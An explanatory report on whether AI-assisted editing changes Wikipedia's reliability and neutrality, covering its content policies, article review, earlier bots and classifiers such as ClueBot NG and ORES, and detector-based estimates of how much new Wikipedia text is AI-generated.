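# Does AI-assisted editing change how reliable and neutral Wikipedia is?

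## What makes Wikipedia reliable and neutral, and what counts as AI-assisted editing?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it in January 2001, and it now has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs the servers and software and leaves the articles and most of the rules about them to the volunteers. Contributors don't have to give a name or an email address. Roughly 40,000 people edit the English edition about five or more times a month.

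Software has helped Wikipedia's volunteers since 2002, when the first bots (programs that edit automatically under their own accounts) started running. Within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, an editor had used it to draft an article. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text on request. Whether such help makes the encyclopedia less reliable or neutral depends partly on what those words mean on Wikipedia, where their meanings differ somewhat from everyday use.

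### The three core content policies

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable published source. Quotations and any claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge need an inline citation, meaning a reference attached to the passage itself. The cited source has to "directly support" the claim, which editors take to mean that the information appears explicitly in the source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact may not add it until a reliable source has published it.

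The policy page used to put this as "verifiability, not truth". This is a practical standard because editors are mostly anonymous and nobody checks their credentials. Two editors arguing about what is true may never agree, but they can open a book to check whether page 40 contains a given statement. However, when the reliable sources are wrong, a wrong article can comply with the policy. Some editors dislike this, and the essay *Verifiability, and truth* argues that content must also conform to known, objective facts.

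Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in rough proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's own community does not matter. The policy also covers tone. Editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and write "said" where "claimed" would hint at doubt.

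Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger thinks the current neutrality policy is no longer neutral. In his 2002 draft of the policy, he told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was correct. He contrasts this with the current wording, which includes the word "proportionately". An article that gives a fringe medical theory one dismissive sentence may meet the current policy but fail Sanger's test, so researchers have to choose a standard before they score neutrality.

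Wikipedia's no original research policy adds a rule that the other two policies lack, which is that editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. The policy page illustrates this with two versions of a sentence. The first gives the United Nations' aim of maintaining peace and continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars". The second replaces "but" with "and" and says "only 160 wars". Both use the same two facts, which an editor could source, so someone checking each fact separately would accept both versions, even though the first implies that the UN failed and the second that it succeeded.

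### How a new article gets reviewed

Someone created an article called "Nova Scotia Guard" on English Wikipedia on 1 July 2025. A 2026 ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's bug tracker, titled *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, records the article's dates, which give a fair idea of how Wikipedia handles new articles.

An author can submit a draft, which a volunteer reviews before publication, or publish directly. Novem Linguae compares the two routes from a reviewer's side in *Differences between AFC and NPP reviewing*. Reviewers can judge a draft as soon as its author submits it, but they must wait an hour before moving a directly published article to draft or proposing its deletion, unless it is something as serious as an attack page. Accepted drafts also get a second check, because they join the same review queue as directly published articles.

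That queue belongs to the new page patrol. *New Page Patrol receives a much-needed software upgrade* (Walton and Novem Linguae, 2024) describes the patrol as volunteers who aim to review every new article by newer editors. Until a patroller marks a page as reviewed, the software signals search engines not to list it. Articles by experienced authors with the "autopatrolled" right skip the queue. "Nova Scotia Guard" stayed in the queue for 67 days, until 6 September. Google still had not listed it the following February, but that was due to a fault, which was the reason for the ticket. The signal to search engines also lapses after 90 days even if nobody has reviewed the page, so if the queue grows long enough, unreviewed text reaches the public through Google.

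Patrollers have to check whether a page has grounds for speedy deletion, and check its title and its notability, which means whether independent reliable sources have covered the topic in some depth. Novem Linguae lists these steps as mandatory, and lists maintenance tags and categories as optional. Comparing each sentence with its source is not on the mandatory list. This routine seems to me sensible for spam and hoaxes about non-existent bands, but weaker against a fluent article on a real topic whose cited sources do not contain what the text attributes to them.

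(Correction to the sentence above, which I garbled: it should read "This routine seems sensible for spam and for hoaxes about non-existent bands, and weaker against a fluent article on a real topic whose citations do not contain what the text attributes to them.")

A patroller who finds a problem can tag the page, move it to draft or seek its deletion. An administrator can delete a page without discussion if it meets one of the listed grounds for speedy deletion. Contested cases go to a public discussion, which normally lasts about a week. Editors argue from policy, and a "closer" reads the arguments and decides. Other editions work similarly. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Who Decides What Stays and Why?*, studied 47,030 such discussions on Chinese Wikipedia, where the closer's decision is binding.

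Few people do this work. North8000, in *New pages patrol/Practical tips*, estimates that about 450 new articles a day need manual review and that the 30 most active reviewers handle some 80% of them, or about 12 each. The backlog varied widely even before chatbots. It stood at some 22,000 articles in 2016, and according to The Signpost's *NPP work gets better* (2018), reviewers had cut it to 700 by June 2018.

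After patrol, checking an article is left to whoever happens to read it. Any editor can revert (undo) a change and argue the point on the article's talk page. An editor who finds that a source doesn't support a claim can remove the claim or tag it "failed verification". The burden of proof starts with the person who adds material. Once that person has supplied a source they believe in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who removes the material must name a specific problem with it. A citation that merely looks right therefore takes much less work to add than to challenge.

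### Who makes the rules

English Wikipedia's written rules differ in how binding they are. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, a policy is a standard that all users should normally follow. A guideline sets out best practice for particular contexts and allows occasional exceptions. An essay is the opinion of one or more editors and is not binding. Essays and policies have the same style of shortcut ("WP:" and some capitals), so newcomers can easily confuse the two. If a guideline seems to conflict with a policy, editors may follow the policy until someone resolves the conflict.

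To create a policy or guideline, editors usually open a request for comment, a public discussion that runs for at least a week and sometimes a couple of months. An experienced editor who took no part then judges the consensus by weighing the arguments rather than just counting votes. Support must be fairly strong but need not be unanimous, and a proposal that doesn't win it within a reasonable time fails. Most new policies describe what experienced editors already do. Editors may have no settled practice for a new technology, which probably makes agreement slower.

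Editors also enforce the rules. They start with persuasion, but administrators can block people who keep breaking them, and an elected Arbitration Committee handles disputes that nothing else has resolved.

### How accurate was Wikipedia before chatbots?

The best-known test dates from December 2005, when the journal *Nature* asked reviewers to compare 42 science entries in Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. *Nature* tried to conceal which encyclopedia each entry came from. Reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors.

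Britannica called *Nature*'s study "fatally flawed", objecting that it used excerpts and compilations of some Britannica entries and did not check its reviewers' assertions. Britannica added that its own faults were more often omissions, while Wikipedia's were more often false statements. *Nature* admitted using compilations but stood by its conclusion. Even if *Nature* is right, 42 entries are a small sample.

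Other comparisons from the period had similar results. In 2006, the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans with those in two rival reference works. He found Wikipedia "surprisingly accurate" on names, dates and events but poor at separating important details from trivial ones. In 2007, the German magazine *c't* found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial competitors. On neutrality, however, Harvard Business School studies from 2012 and 2014 found Wikipedia significantly more biased than Britannica, and attributed this more to the length of its articles than to slanted editing.

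No newer study has really replaced the *Nature* study. The science communicator Jonathan Jarry noted in 2024 that almost every science paper on Wikipedia's reliability still cited it, and warned that such research soon goes out of date. Quality also varies enormously within the site. Amy Bruckman, a professor who studies online communities, has said that Wikipedia as a whole may be the most accurate information humans have created, but that its short articles are sometimes "total garbage". According to a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's citation needed page, 520,608 articles had a "citation needed" tag. That count includes only the gaps that someone had noticed.

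These comparisons mostly covered established topics that other encyclopedias also covered. Articles on such topics differ from a newcomer's new article, so the fair comparison for a new AI-written article is a new human-written one on a similar topic, after a similar amount of review.

### Six levels of assistance

In this report, an AI-assisted edit is any change in which software that learns from data suggested, wrote, translated or checked part of the content. The following scale orders these very different activities by how much the software decides.

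| Level | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | Follows fixed instructions | Writes the instructions and answers for the results |
| Machine-learning classifier | Scores or flags text and edits | Writes the text; usually decides what to do about a flag |
| Machine translation | Words an existing article in another language | Chooses the article and corrects the translation |
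| LLM copyediting | Rewords text that a person wrote | Supplies the claims and sources |
| LLM drafting | Produces claims and wording, sometimes citations | Chooses the topic and, ideally, checks everything |
| Autonomous agent | Finds sources, writes and saves edits in sequence | Sets the goal and perhaps reviews afterwards |

Rule-based bots fall outside the definition because they don't learn, but they are useful for comparison. In 2002, Rambot turned census data into short articles about American towns, and any mistakes would have come from the data or the template. ClueBot NG, which has been used against vandalism since 2010, runs under a bot account but uses a classifier. It belongs with the classifiers because the scale is based on what the software decides. An LLM that only checks whether a source supports a sentence, without changing the wording, is closer to a classifier than to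 a drafting tool.

The boundaries between these levels blur in practice. An editor who asks a model to "improve the flow" of a paragraph can get back a new claim without noticing that copyediting has become drafting. English Wikipedia's March 2026 ban draws a line between these levels, with exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own writing. An edit history shows which account saved a change, but not necessarily how much of it a model wrote. Researchers have proposed a system for tagging AI involvement, which The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, covered in June.

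### Four things that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether AI makes Wikipedia better or worse measure at least four different outcomes.

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, which usually takes an expert to judge. It is supported by its source if the cited work contains it, which anyone with access to the work can check. A statement can be one without the other. An editor who faithfully reports a newspaper's mistake adds a claim that is supported but inaccurate. An LLM can write a true sentence and cite a real article that never mentions the matter, so a reader can't confirm the sentence from the citation.

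Neutrality of wording concerns loaded or promotional language, which researchers can look for sentence by sentence. Neutrality of selection concerns which facts, views and sources an article includes and how much space each gets, so researchers have to know what the article left out to judge it. A biography that lists every lawsuit against a politician and none of her legislation could be accurate, fully sourced and flat in tone, but badly unbalanced. Software that removes adjectives such as "breathtaking" would improve an article's score for wording without correcting this kind of imbalance.

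## What did bots and machine learning do to Wikipedia before chatbots?

Software had been writing, sorting and undoing Wikipedia text for twenty years before ChatGPT. Researchers studied much of this activity, but mostly looked at coverage, how fast vandalism was removed and whether new editors stayed. Fewer studies measured accuracy or neutrality directly, so research from this period answers only part of the question.

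### Bots that wrote articles

The first Wikipedia bot, Rambot, used census data to start the vast majority of English Wikipedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties. A program of this kind fills the blanks in a template with values from a table. Because it uses only the table, it can't make up a town or attribute a figure to a book that doesn't contain it. A wrong figure in the table causes an error in one article, while a badly worded template causes errors in thousands, though the operator can correct them all in another run.

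Rambot still affected which facts the encyclopedia covered. Because it started from census data, its article on a village consisted of demographic statistics rather than other information, such as local history. Nobody had to be biased for this to happen, since the census was the data available.

Sverker Johansson, a Swedish editor, took the method much further. His program Lsjbot writes articles about species and about geographical features such as rivers and mountains. When Swedish Wikipedia passed one million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had created 454,000 of them. By January 2019 it had created 9.5 million articles across all editions, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano, a Philippine language that Johansson's wife speaks natively. Cebuano Wikipedia became the second-largest edition by number of articles. By early 2020, Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of that edition's 29.5 million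 edits, and the edition's ten most active editors were all bots.

Critics complained that Lsjbot's articles were short and had little in them, which is a complaint about depth, not accuracy. Johansson replied that human volunteers are mainly young white men who write about what interests them. He has a point that this affects which topics get covered, but a few million articles on beetles and mountains do little to correct the imbalance.

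*Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, cites a finding that over half of all Wikipedia articles never improve in quality. This weakens the usual defence of stubs (very short articles), which is that somebody will expand them later. An edition with few human editors has even less chance of filling in its stubs. The review also notes that programs generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. An edition's article count is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it.

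Swedish Wikipedia's editors became less supportive of the practice ("opinions shifted," Johansson said), and Lsjbot no longer creates articles in Swedish. English Wikipedia requires approval before anyone creates pages on a large scale, which editors have loosely taken to mean more than 25 or 50 pages. Since a request for comment in 2022, Wikipedia's bot policy has also required most mass-created articles to cite at least one independent source that covers the subject in some depth, which a row in a database normally wouldn't do.

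### How ClueBot NG decides what to revert

Bots that write whole articles have always been uncommon. Bots more typically clean up, and the best-known cleanup bot is ClueBot NG. Its developers estimated that its 2007 predecessor, ClueBot, which followed fixed rules, caught about 5% of vandalism.

ClueBot NG instead learns from past edits that volunteers have labeled as vandalism or legitimate. Its artificial neural network (a program that picks up patterns from examples) scores each new edit to an article by how much it resembles vandalism. If the score is above a set threshold, the bot restores the previous version, sometimes within seconds, and leaves a warning on the person's talk page, unless a further check stops it. One such check keeps the bot from reverting the same person on the same article twice in a day, so that someone whose good edit was removed can put it back. People can report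 mistakes, and volunteers then label the reported edits and add them to the training collection.

To set the threshold, the operators decide what share of legitimate edits they will let the bot wrongly revert. They then run the network on labelled edits it did not train on and pick the score that gives this false positive rate. A lower threshold catches more vandalism but also reverts more legitimate edits.

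In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the discussion of the bot's live trial, editors argued about the right false positive rate, the share of good edits the bot reverts by mistake. The developers had started at 0.5% and soon halved it to 0.25%, at which they said the bot eliminated over half of all vandalism. An editor called Stepheng3 pointed out that this rate, one good edit in 400, looks worse as a share of the bot's reverts. If 10% of edits are malicious and the bot catches 60% of those, then out of 10,000 edits it would correctly revert 600 and wrongly revert 22 or 23, so about one revert in 28 would be a mistake. At 2,500 reverts a day, Wikipedia would lose 90 good edits daily. Stepheng3 added that most of the people affected were newcomers with fewer than ten edits.

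Crispy1989, one of the developers, answered that the bot would free volunteers to write articles, and that the later checks kept the real error rate below the stated one. Another editor, Peter Karlsen, wanted a rate of 0.1%. But he noted that if a stricter threshold halved both the mistakes and the vandalism caught, each revert would be as likely to be wrong as before.

Crispy1989 raised the threshold anyway. At the new setting the bot made no mistakes on 963 legitimate test edits, which he took to mean an error rate of about 0.1%. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, since a bot with the old 0.25% rate would pass the same test about 9% of the time. After the change, one editor had to check more than 100 live reverts to find a single mistake, which is consistent with an improvement. The bot also caught less vandalism than before. The test set was too small to show exactly how much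 less, but Crispy1989 thought the bot still caught more than five times as much as the old ClueBot, which would be more than 25% of vandalism.

More data would have settled these numbers, but not the editors' main disagreement, which was over how much vandalism has to be removed to justify discouraging one newcomer.

### What happened when the bot went offline

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing how long damaging edits lasted with and without the bot. Without it, the time to revert them almost doubled. At first, Wikipedians also reverted a significantly smaller proportion of the edits made during the outages, but they got to those edits eventually.

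Studying the bot's outages is better than comparing years with and without a bot, because the outages presumably had nothing to do with how much vandalism there was that week. They suggest that the bot mainly saved time. Readers were more likely to see damage during an outage, but volunteers did the extra repair work themselves, so someone reading the article much later would probably have found the same text either way.

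The result applies to damage that people notice. A plausible but false date might get past both the bot and the patrollers, and a study that counts reverts would then miss it.

### The cost to newcomers

Research gave some support to Stepheng3's worry about newcomers. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker and colleagues named the tools that reject contributions and the general strictness of quality control among the key reasons Wikipedia was keeping fewer of its new editors.

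*Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), a Governance Across Borders blog post, summarises research which found that the proportion of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but that more of them were having their work reverted in their first session. This counts against the explanation that reverts rose simply because newcomers got worse. The tools used to revert edits included bots and semi-automated programs such as Huggle and Twinkle, which let a person reject edits very quickly.

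The cause is uncertain. Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's rules had become harder to change, especially when newer editors proposed the changes, and this could put people off even without any software. ClueBot NG arrived in 2010, several years after the trend began, so it can't have started it. During the trial, Crispy1989 had objected that nobody had proved that people leave after being wrongly reverted. The later research came closer to showing this, but it didn't isolate the effect of any one bot.

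In November 2010 an unregistered editor whose edit the bot had mistakenly reverted wrote on the trial page that the bot's warning was harsh and didn't make clear that the recipient could undo the revert. The editor hadn't reported the mistake because doing so looked too daunting, but still thought the bot was worth having and suggested leaving it as it was.

A count of vandalism removed would not measure the loss of such people. If they leave, Wikipedia has fewer volunteers to check its articles years later, so a tool can improve the text today but make it harder to maintain.

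### ORES and the right to argue with a score

Halfaker's next project, launched in late 2015, was the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which treated newcomers' mistakes differently from malice. ORES supplied scores that people and other programs could use as they liked, but it did not edit anything itself. *Wikipedia AI Software Looks to Banish Trolls*, in the trade publication RTInsights, lists three models that estimated whether an edit was damaging, whether its author meant well and whether somebody would revert it. Another model graded whole articles.

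Separate scores for damage and good faith help patrollers tell honest mistakes from vandalism. If a newcomer adds a true fact but accidentally breaks a table, a patroller can fix the table and leave a friendly note. A tool with a single "vandalism" score might just undo the whole edit.

According to its own documentation, ORES would probably miss sarcasm and other clever vandalism. A more important weakness for AI-generated text is that a long, tidy article could get a good grade even if its sources didn't support it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes article-quality models as working from measurable signals such as length, structure, sourcing and revision history. A program can count citations without checking what the sources say.

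ORES's designers expected people to disagree with it, since editors argue about what counts as a damaging edit. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2019) wanted volunteers to develop and use machine learning on their own terms, and thought a classifier should be as provisional and open to revision as an encyclopedia article. They contrast this with the usual approach, in which developers build the most precise classifier they can for a "known ground truth" and then give it to users as a finished product, which users have to treat as a black box.

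ORES's source code, data and performance statistics were public, and editors could build training datasets and commission new models. An editor who thought ORES was unfair to some group of contributors could look at the examples behind it and propose better ones. This openness made wrong scores easier to notice, though it didn't guarantee correct ones. Reeves and Simperl cite interviews in which editors accepted machine learning on roughly these terms, with people in overall control and outputs that they could understand. The Foundation has since replaced ORES with LiftWing.

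### Did the bots fight each other?

Researchers also worried that well-meant bots would interfere with each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied reverts between bots in several language editions from 2001 to 2010. It treated systematic reverts as a sign of disagreement and concluded that even bots designed to be helpful come into conflict. The press covered the study widely.

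Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with seven editions and data up to the end of 2016, and also read many of the edits. One supposed fight was over a page called "Japan-United States relations", which only forwards readers to the real article, whose title has a longer dash. In February 2009, an editor renamed the article by putting spaces around the dash. The forwarding page now pointed to an outdated title, so a bot, Xqbot, updated it. In September, another editor took the spaces out again. A second bot, DarknessBot, updated the forwarding page, which returned it to its state before Xqbot's edit. By the standard definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the two editors.

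Fixing redirects and maintaining links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. Of 561,936 reverts, 93.9% drew no revert in return. The median time between the original edit and its reversal was 62 days, which suggests that most reverts were not part of a fight. About 1.5% of the reverts belonged to longer exchanges between the same two bots on the same article. Some bots did fight, and in the two worst cases a pair of bots reverted each other 41 times each.

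Geiger and Halfaker were insiders who had each edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, but they published their data and code. A more serious problem is that their data runs six years past that of Tsvetkova and colleagues and includes a huge clean-up in 2013, when bots removed links that had become redundant. On English Wikipedia the median time to revert was 26 days in 2008 and 299 days in 2016, so the earlier period may well have had more real conflict. Even so, Geiger and Halfaker make a much stronger case about what a revert means. The same caution about interpreting reverts applies to any study that uses them to judge AI-assisted edits.

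### How a bot gets approval, and what chatbot text lacks

Addbot did most of the 2013 clean-up, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission that February from the Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that has existed in some form since 2004. In his request, the 32nd task he had proposed for the account, he explained that the bot would check whether Wikidata, a central database, already held an article's links to other language editions, and if so delete those links from the article. The group discussed the task and approved it within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where the bot would run.

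Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to show that a bot is harmless and useful, and that editors agree the task needs doing. The Bot Approvals Group then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. An approved bot runs under a separate, clearly automated account whose user page identifies the operator. The operator must answer questions and remains responsible for any damage. A completely new task usually needs a new request. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and the group can withdraw its approval.

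The policy is especially strict about edits that require judgement. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling or grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which an apparent mistake is correct. They can be allowed to revert vandalism if the community has accepted a particular false positive rate, which is why the dispute over 0.25% mattered.

An editor who pastes text from a chatbot into an article skips nearly all of this. Addbot had one task, which other people could understand and test beforehand. A chatbot can produce text on any subject, so a trial on articles about rivers would be little evidence of how well it writes biographies. No committee approves the chatbot for the job, and there is no agreed error rate. The edit is also usually unlabeled, and Song and colleagues note that this makes the text hard to trace.

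The comparison is less clear-cut for responsibility, because whoever saves a chatbot's text is accountable for it, as with any other edit. But Shoreland knew what his program did and could change its code, while most people who use a chatbot can do neither. The bot policy can treat very fast semi-automated editing by humans as bot activity, but someone who adds one generated article a week would be well below that speed.

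Some of these gaps come from how people use LLMs rather than from the models themselves. A Korean Wikipedia editor developed WikiVault, an LLM-based tool for translating and drafting articles. It tags every edit made through it so that other editors can find and check them.

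## How much of Wikipedia's new text is written by AI?

Most people who paste chatbot text into Wikipedia don't label it, so researchers estimate how much there is with AI detectors, which are classifiers that use the writing itself to estimate whether an LLM wrote a passage. The estimates range from about 5% of new English articles in August 2024 to about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes drafts, and both depend on how often the detectors are wrong.

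### How a detector works

An LLM generates text one likely word (or piece of a word) at a time, so other LLMs can usually predict its output fairly well. The standard measure of this predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. A detector that relied only on low perplexity would make many mistakes, because predictability also depends on the subject. For example, a chatbot's article on an obscure beetle may contain far more improbable words than a person's article on a railway station.

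Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this by using two LLMs:

score = log(perplexity) ÷ log(cross-perplexity)

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to one model. Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, according to the other. An unusual subject raises both, so its effect on the score largely cancels out. A low score means that the words are about as predictable as an LLM's would be, and Binoculars classifies the text as AI-generated.

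Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, learns from labelled examples, much as ClueBot NG did to detect vandalism. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-generated, and then labels the whole text. GPTZero is another commercial detector, but outsiders cannot see how it works.

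Researchers can set an AI detector's threshold much as ClueBot NG's operators set theirs, but they use articles from before ChatGPT, almost all of which were written by people. To get a false positive rate of 1%, they choose the score at which the detector flags 1% of those articles.

### The first estimate

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) calibrated two AI detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,965 English articles from before March 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. They then tested 2,909 articles created in August 2024, leaving out any with fewer than 100 words. GPTZero flagged 156 of them (5.4%) and Binoculars 96 (3.3%). They subtracted a 1% false positive rate from GPTZero's figure to reach their estimate of 4.36%. The paper also reports that Binoculars flagged 31 of the old articles and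 GPTZero 39, which is 1.3% rather than 1%, so the estimate should perhaps be nearer 4%.

The two tools' flags overlapped on 45 new articles. If the flags had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about five. They didn't overlap on any old articles, which suggests that most of the 45 were AI-generated. Brooks and colleagues found that most of the 45 already carried a warning from moderators or bots, sometimes about LLM text specifically. Three were openly translations.

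The method assumes that old and new articles differ only in their use of AI. But old articles have had years of editing, and in English, articles with more edits had slightly higher AI scores. Binoculars also tends to flag text its models were trained on, which includes older Wikipedia articles but not those written after the training. For both reasons, the tools may wrongly flag fewer than 1% of new articles, so subtracting 1% may be too much.

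Brooks and colleagues found lower shares in German, French and Italian than in English, but this is weak evidence that editors in those languages use AI less. GPTZero was not designed for German or Italian, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues later found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that Binoculars detected only about 15% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark. The shares were also close when counting articles that at least one tool flagged, at 7.1% in English, 6.9% in Italian, 6.4% in German and 5.5% in French. The Italian count is inflated by 57 articles that one prolific editor had translated from French Wikipedia.

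### From a flag rate to a true share

Subtracting the false positive rate corrects for false alarms but not for AI text that the detector misses. Correcting for both requires the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI texts that it catches. Flags come from AI texts that the detector catches and human texts that it wrongly flags, so

flag rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

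and therefore

true share = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of articles overall and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it catches 80% of AI-generated articles, which is an assumption, the true AI-generated share is (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. Out of 10,000 articles, 506 would be AI-generated, and the detector would catch 405 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 9,494 human-written articles, so 19% of its 500 flags would be wrong.

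If the detector catches only 50% of AI text, the same flag rate implies a true share of about 8.2%. The detector would then miss 408 AI articles instead of 101, but the share of flags that are wrong barely changes, at about 18%. Uncertainty about the detector's sensitivity therefore affects estimates of how much AI text there is much more than it affects whether to trust a flag.

How far a flag can be trusted depends on how common AI text is in the group being checked. If the detector catches 80% of AI-generated articles and flags 20% of all the articles it checks, fewer than 4% of its flags would be wrong. But if the same detector checked articles by veteran editors, of which only 1% were AI-generated, more than half of its flags would be wrong. A detector that is good enough to estimate the share of AI text among newcomers' drafts can therefore still be a poor basis for accusing an experienced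 editor.

### Why nobody can count the misses

Old articles give researchers plenty of text that they know people wrote, but they have no similar supply of Wikipedia text known to come from an LLM. They can generate some, but how easy it is to detect depends on the model, the prompt and how much a person then changed. For this reason, Brooks and colleagues didn't try to estimate what share of AI text goes undetected. Wiki Education, a US non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, checks their edits with Pangram. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it acknowledges that it has "no good way" to assess how much AI text Pangram misses.

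Tests on generated text suggest that the accuracy of AI detectors varies widely with the writing task. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had LLMs do tasks that Wikipedia editors say they use them for, such as writing a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarizing an article or making a biased sentence neutral. Four off-the-shelf detectors, including Binoculars, were over 93% accurate on whole articles that GPT-4o had written from a one-line prompt. On the more realistic tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where guessing would score about 50%. The off-the-shelf detectors tested did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so the results don't show how well those would do.

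Detectors trained on the specific task did better, averaging roughly 80% to 92% on text longer than one sentence. Training on whole generated articles helped much less, partly because the detector learned to rely on superficial features such as the symbols around section headings. So a count of flagged articles probably captures entire articles written by a chatbot better than single paragraphs.

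Some evidence on the commercial tools comes from outside Wikipedia. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from websites that earlier reporting had linked to mass-produced AI content. If all 105 were AI-generated, which the researchers could not confirm, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero about 30%. In the American newspaper study, of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI, GPTZero classified 108 as human. At least one of the tools was wrong about each of those 108, but the comparison can't show which.

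The overlap between the two detectors' flags in the 2024 Wikipedia study allows a rough estimate of how many articles were AI-generated. At a 1% false-positive rate, about 28 of Binoculars' 96 flags would be false alarms, leaving 68 correct flags. GPTZero also flagged 45 of these, or about two-thirds. If GPTZero detected two-thirds of all AI-generated articles, the true share in August 2024 was a little under 7%. It could well be higher, since articles that one detector flags are probably easier for the other to detect too. Rewording AI text also makes it harder to detect, so the count is especially likely to miss articles by people who try to hide their use of AI.

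### Newer figures and what they count

The most recent figures come from Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair AI-generated text. In an interview published by IEEE Spectrum on 21 October 2026, she said that work with Pangram, an AI-text detector, put the AI-generated share of new articles and drafts at about 20% in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Besides using the detector, volunteers check edit histories and whether the citations support the text, according to 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese report on the interview.

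The 5% and 20% figures don't show a fourfold increase, because Brooks and colleagues left out drafts, many of which never become articles, and the two figures come from different detectors. If AI text is more common in drafts than in published articles, then the share among new articles that readers see was below 20%. Neither figure describes Wikipedia as a whole, most of which predates ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated an LLM influence of only about 1% in some article categories.

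The fall in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. New rules may have discouraged people from using AI, or more of the AI text may have escaped detection. Counts from before and after a detector update are also not strictly comparable. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the version of Pangram released in May 2026 catches more AI text in long passages and wrongly flags less writing by non-native English speakers.

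Even within one organization, the measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the denominator. Wiki Education brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022, or 5.8%, but that period includes months before ChatGPT existed. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article. Only 314 of Pangram's 1,406 alerts in the second half of that year were in live articles, and most of the others were in sandboxes, which are practice pages. Wiki Education also reports that the flagged share in its student program peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%, but it loosely describes this as a share of both "content" and articles, and most of the hits were outside live articles.

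The same problem affects comparisons with the rest of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Visokay and colleagues estimated a share of 24% for web pages in August 2026, after correcting for false positives and false negatives and excluding pages with little text. The company Graphite estimated that about half of new English-language articles online are mainly AI-generated, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's figure is the closest comparison for new Wikipedia articles, and it is much higher than any of the Wikipedia estimates.

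| Source | Period | What the share is a share of | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | August 2024 | New English Wikipedia articles of 100 words or more | 4.4%, after subtracting false positives |
| Lebleu | Late 2025 | New articles and drafts | About 20% |
| Lebleu | Early 2026 | New articles and drafts | 15 to 16% |
| Wiki Education | Autumn 2025 | Participants, counting alerts in live articles only | 5% |
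| Chavda | July 2026 | All sampled web pages | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | July 2026 | Web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | Web pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 24%, after correcting for errors |
| Axios, on Graphite | Early 2026 | New English-language web articles | About half |

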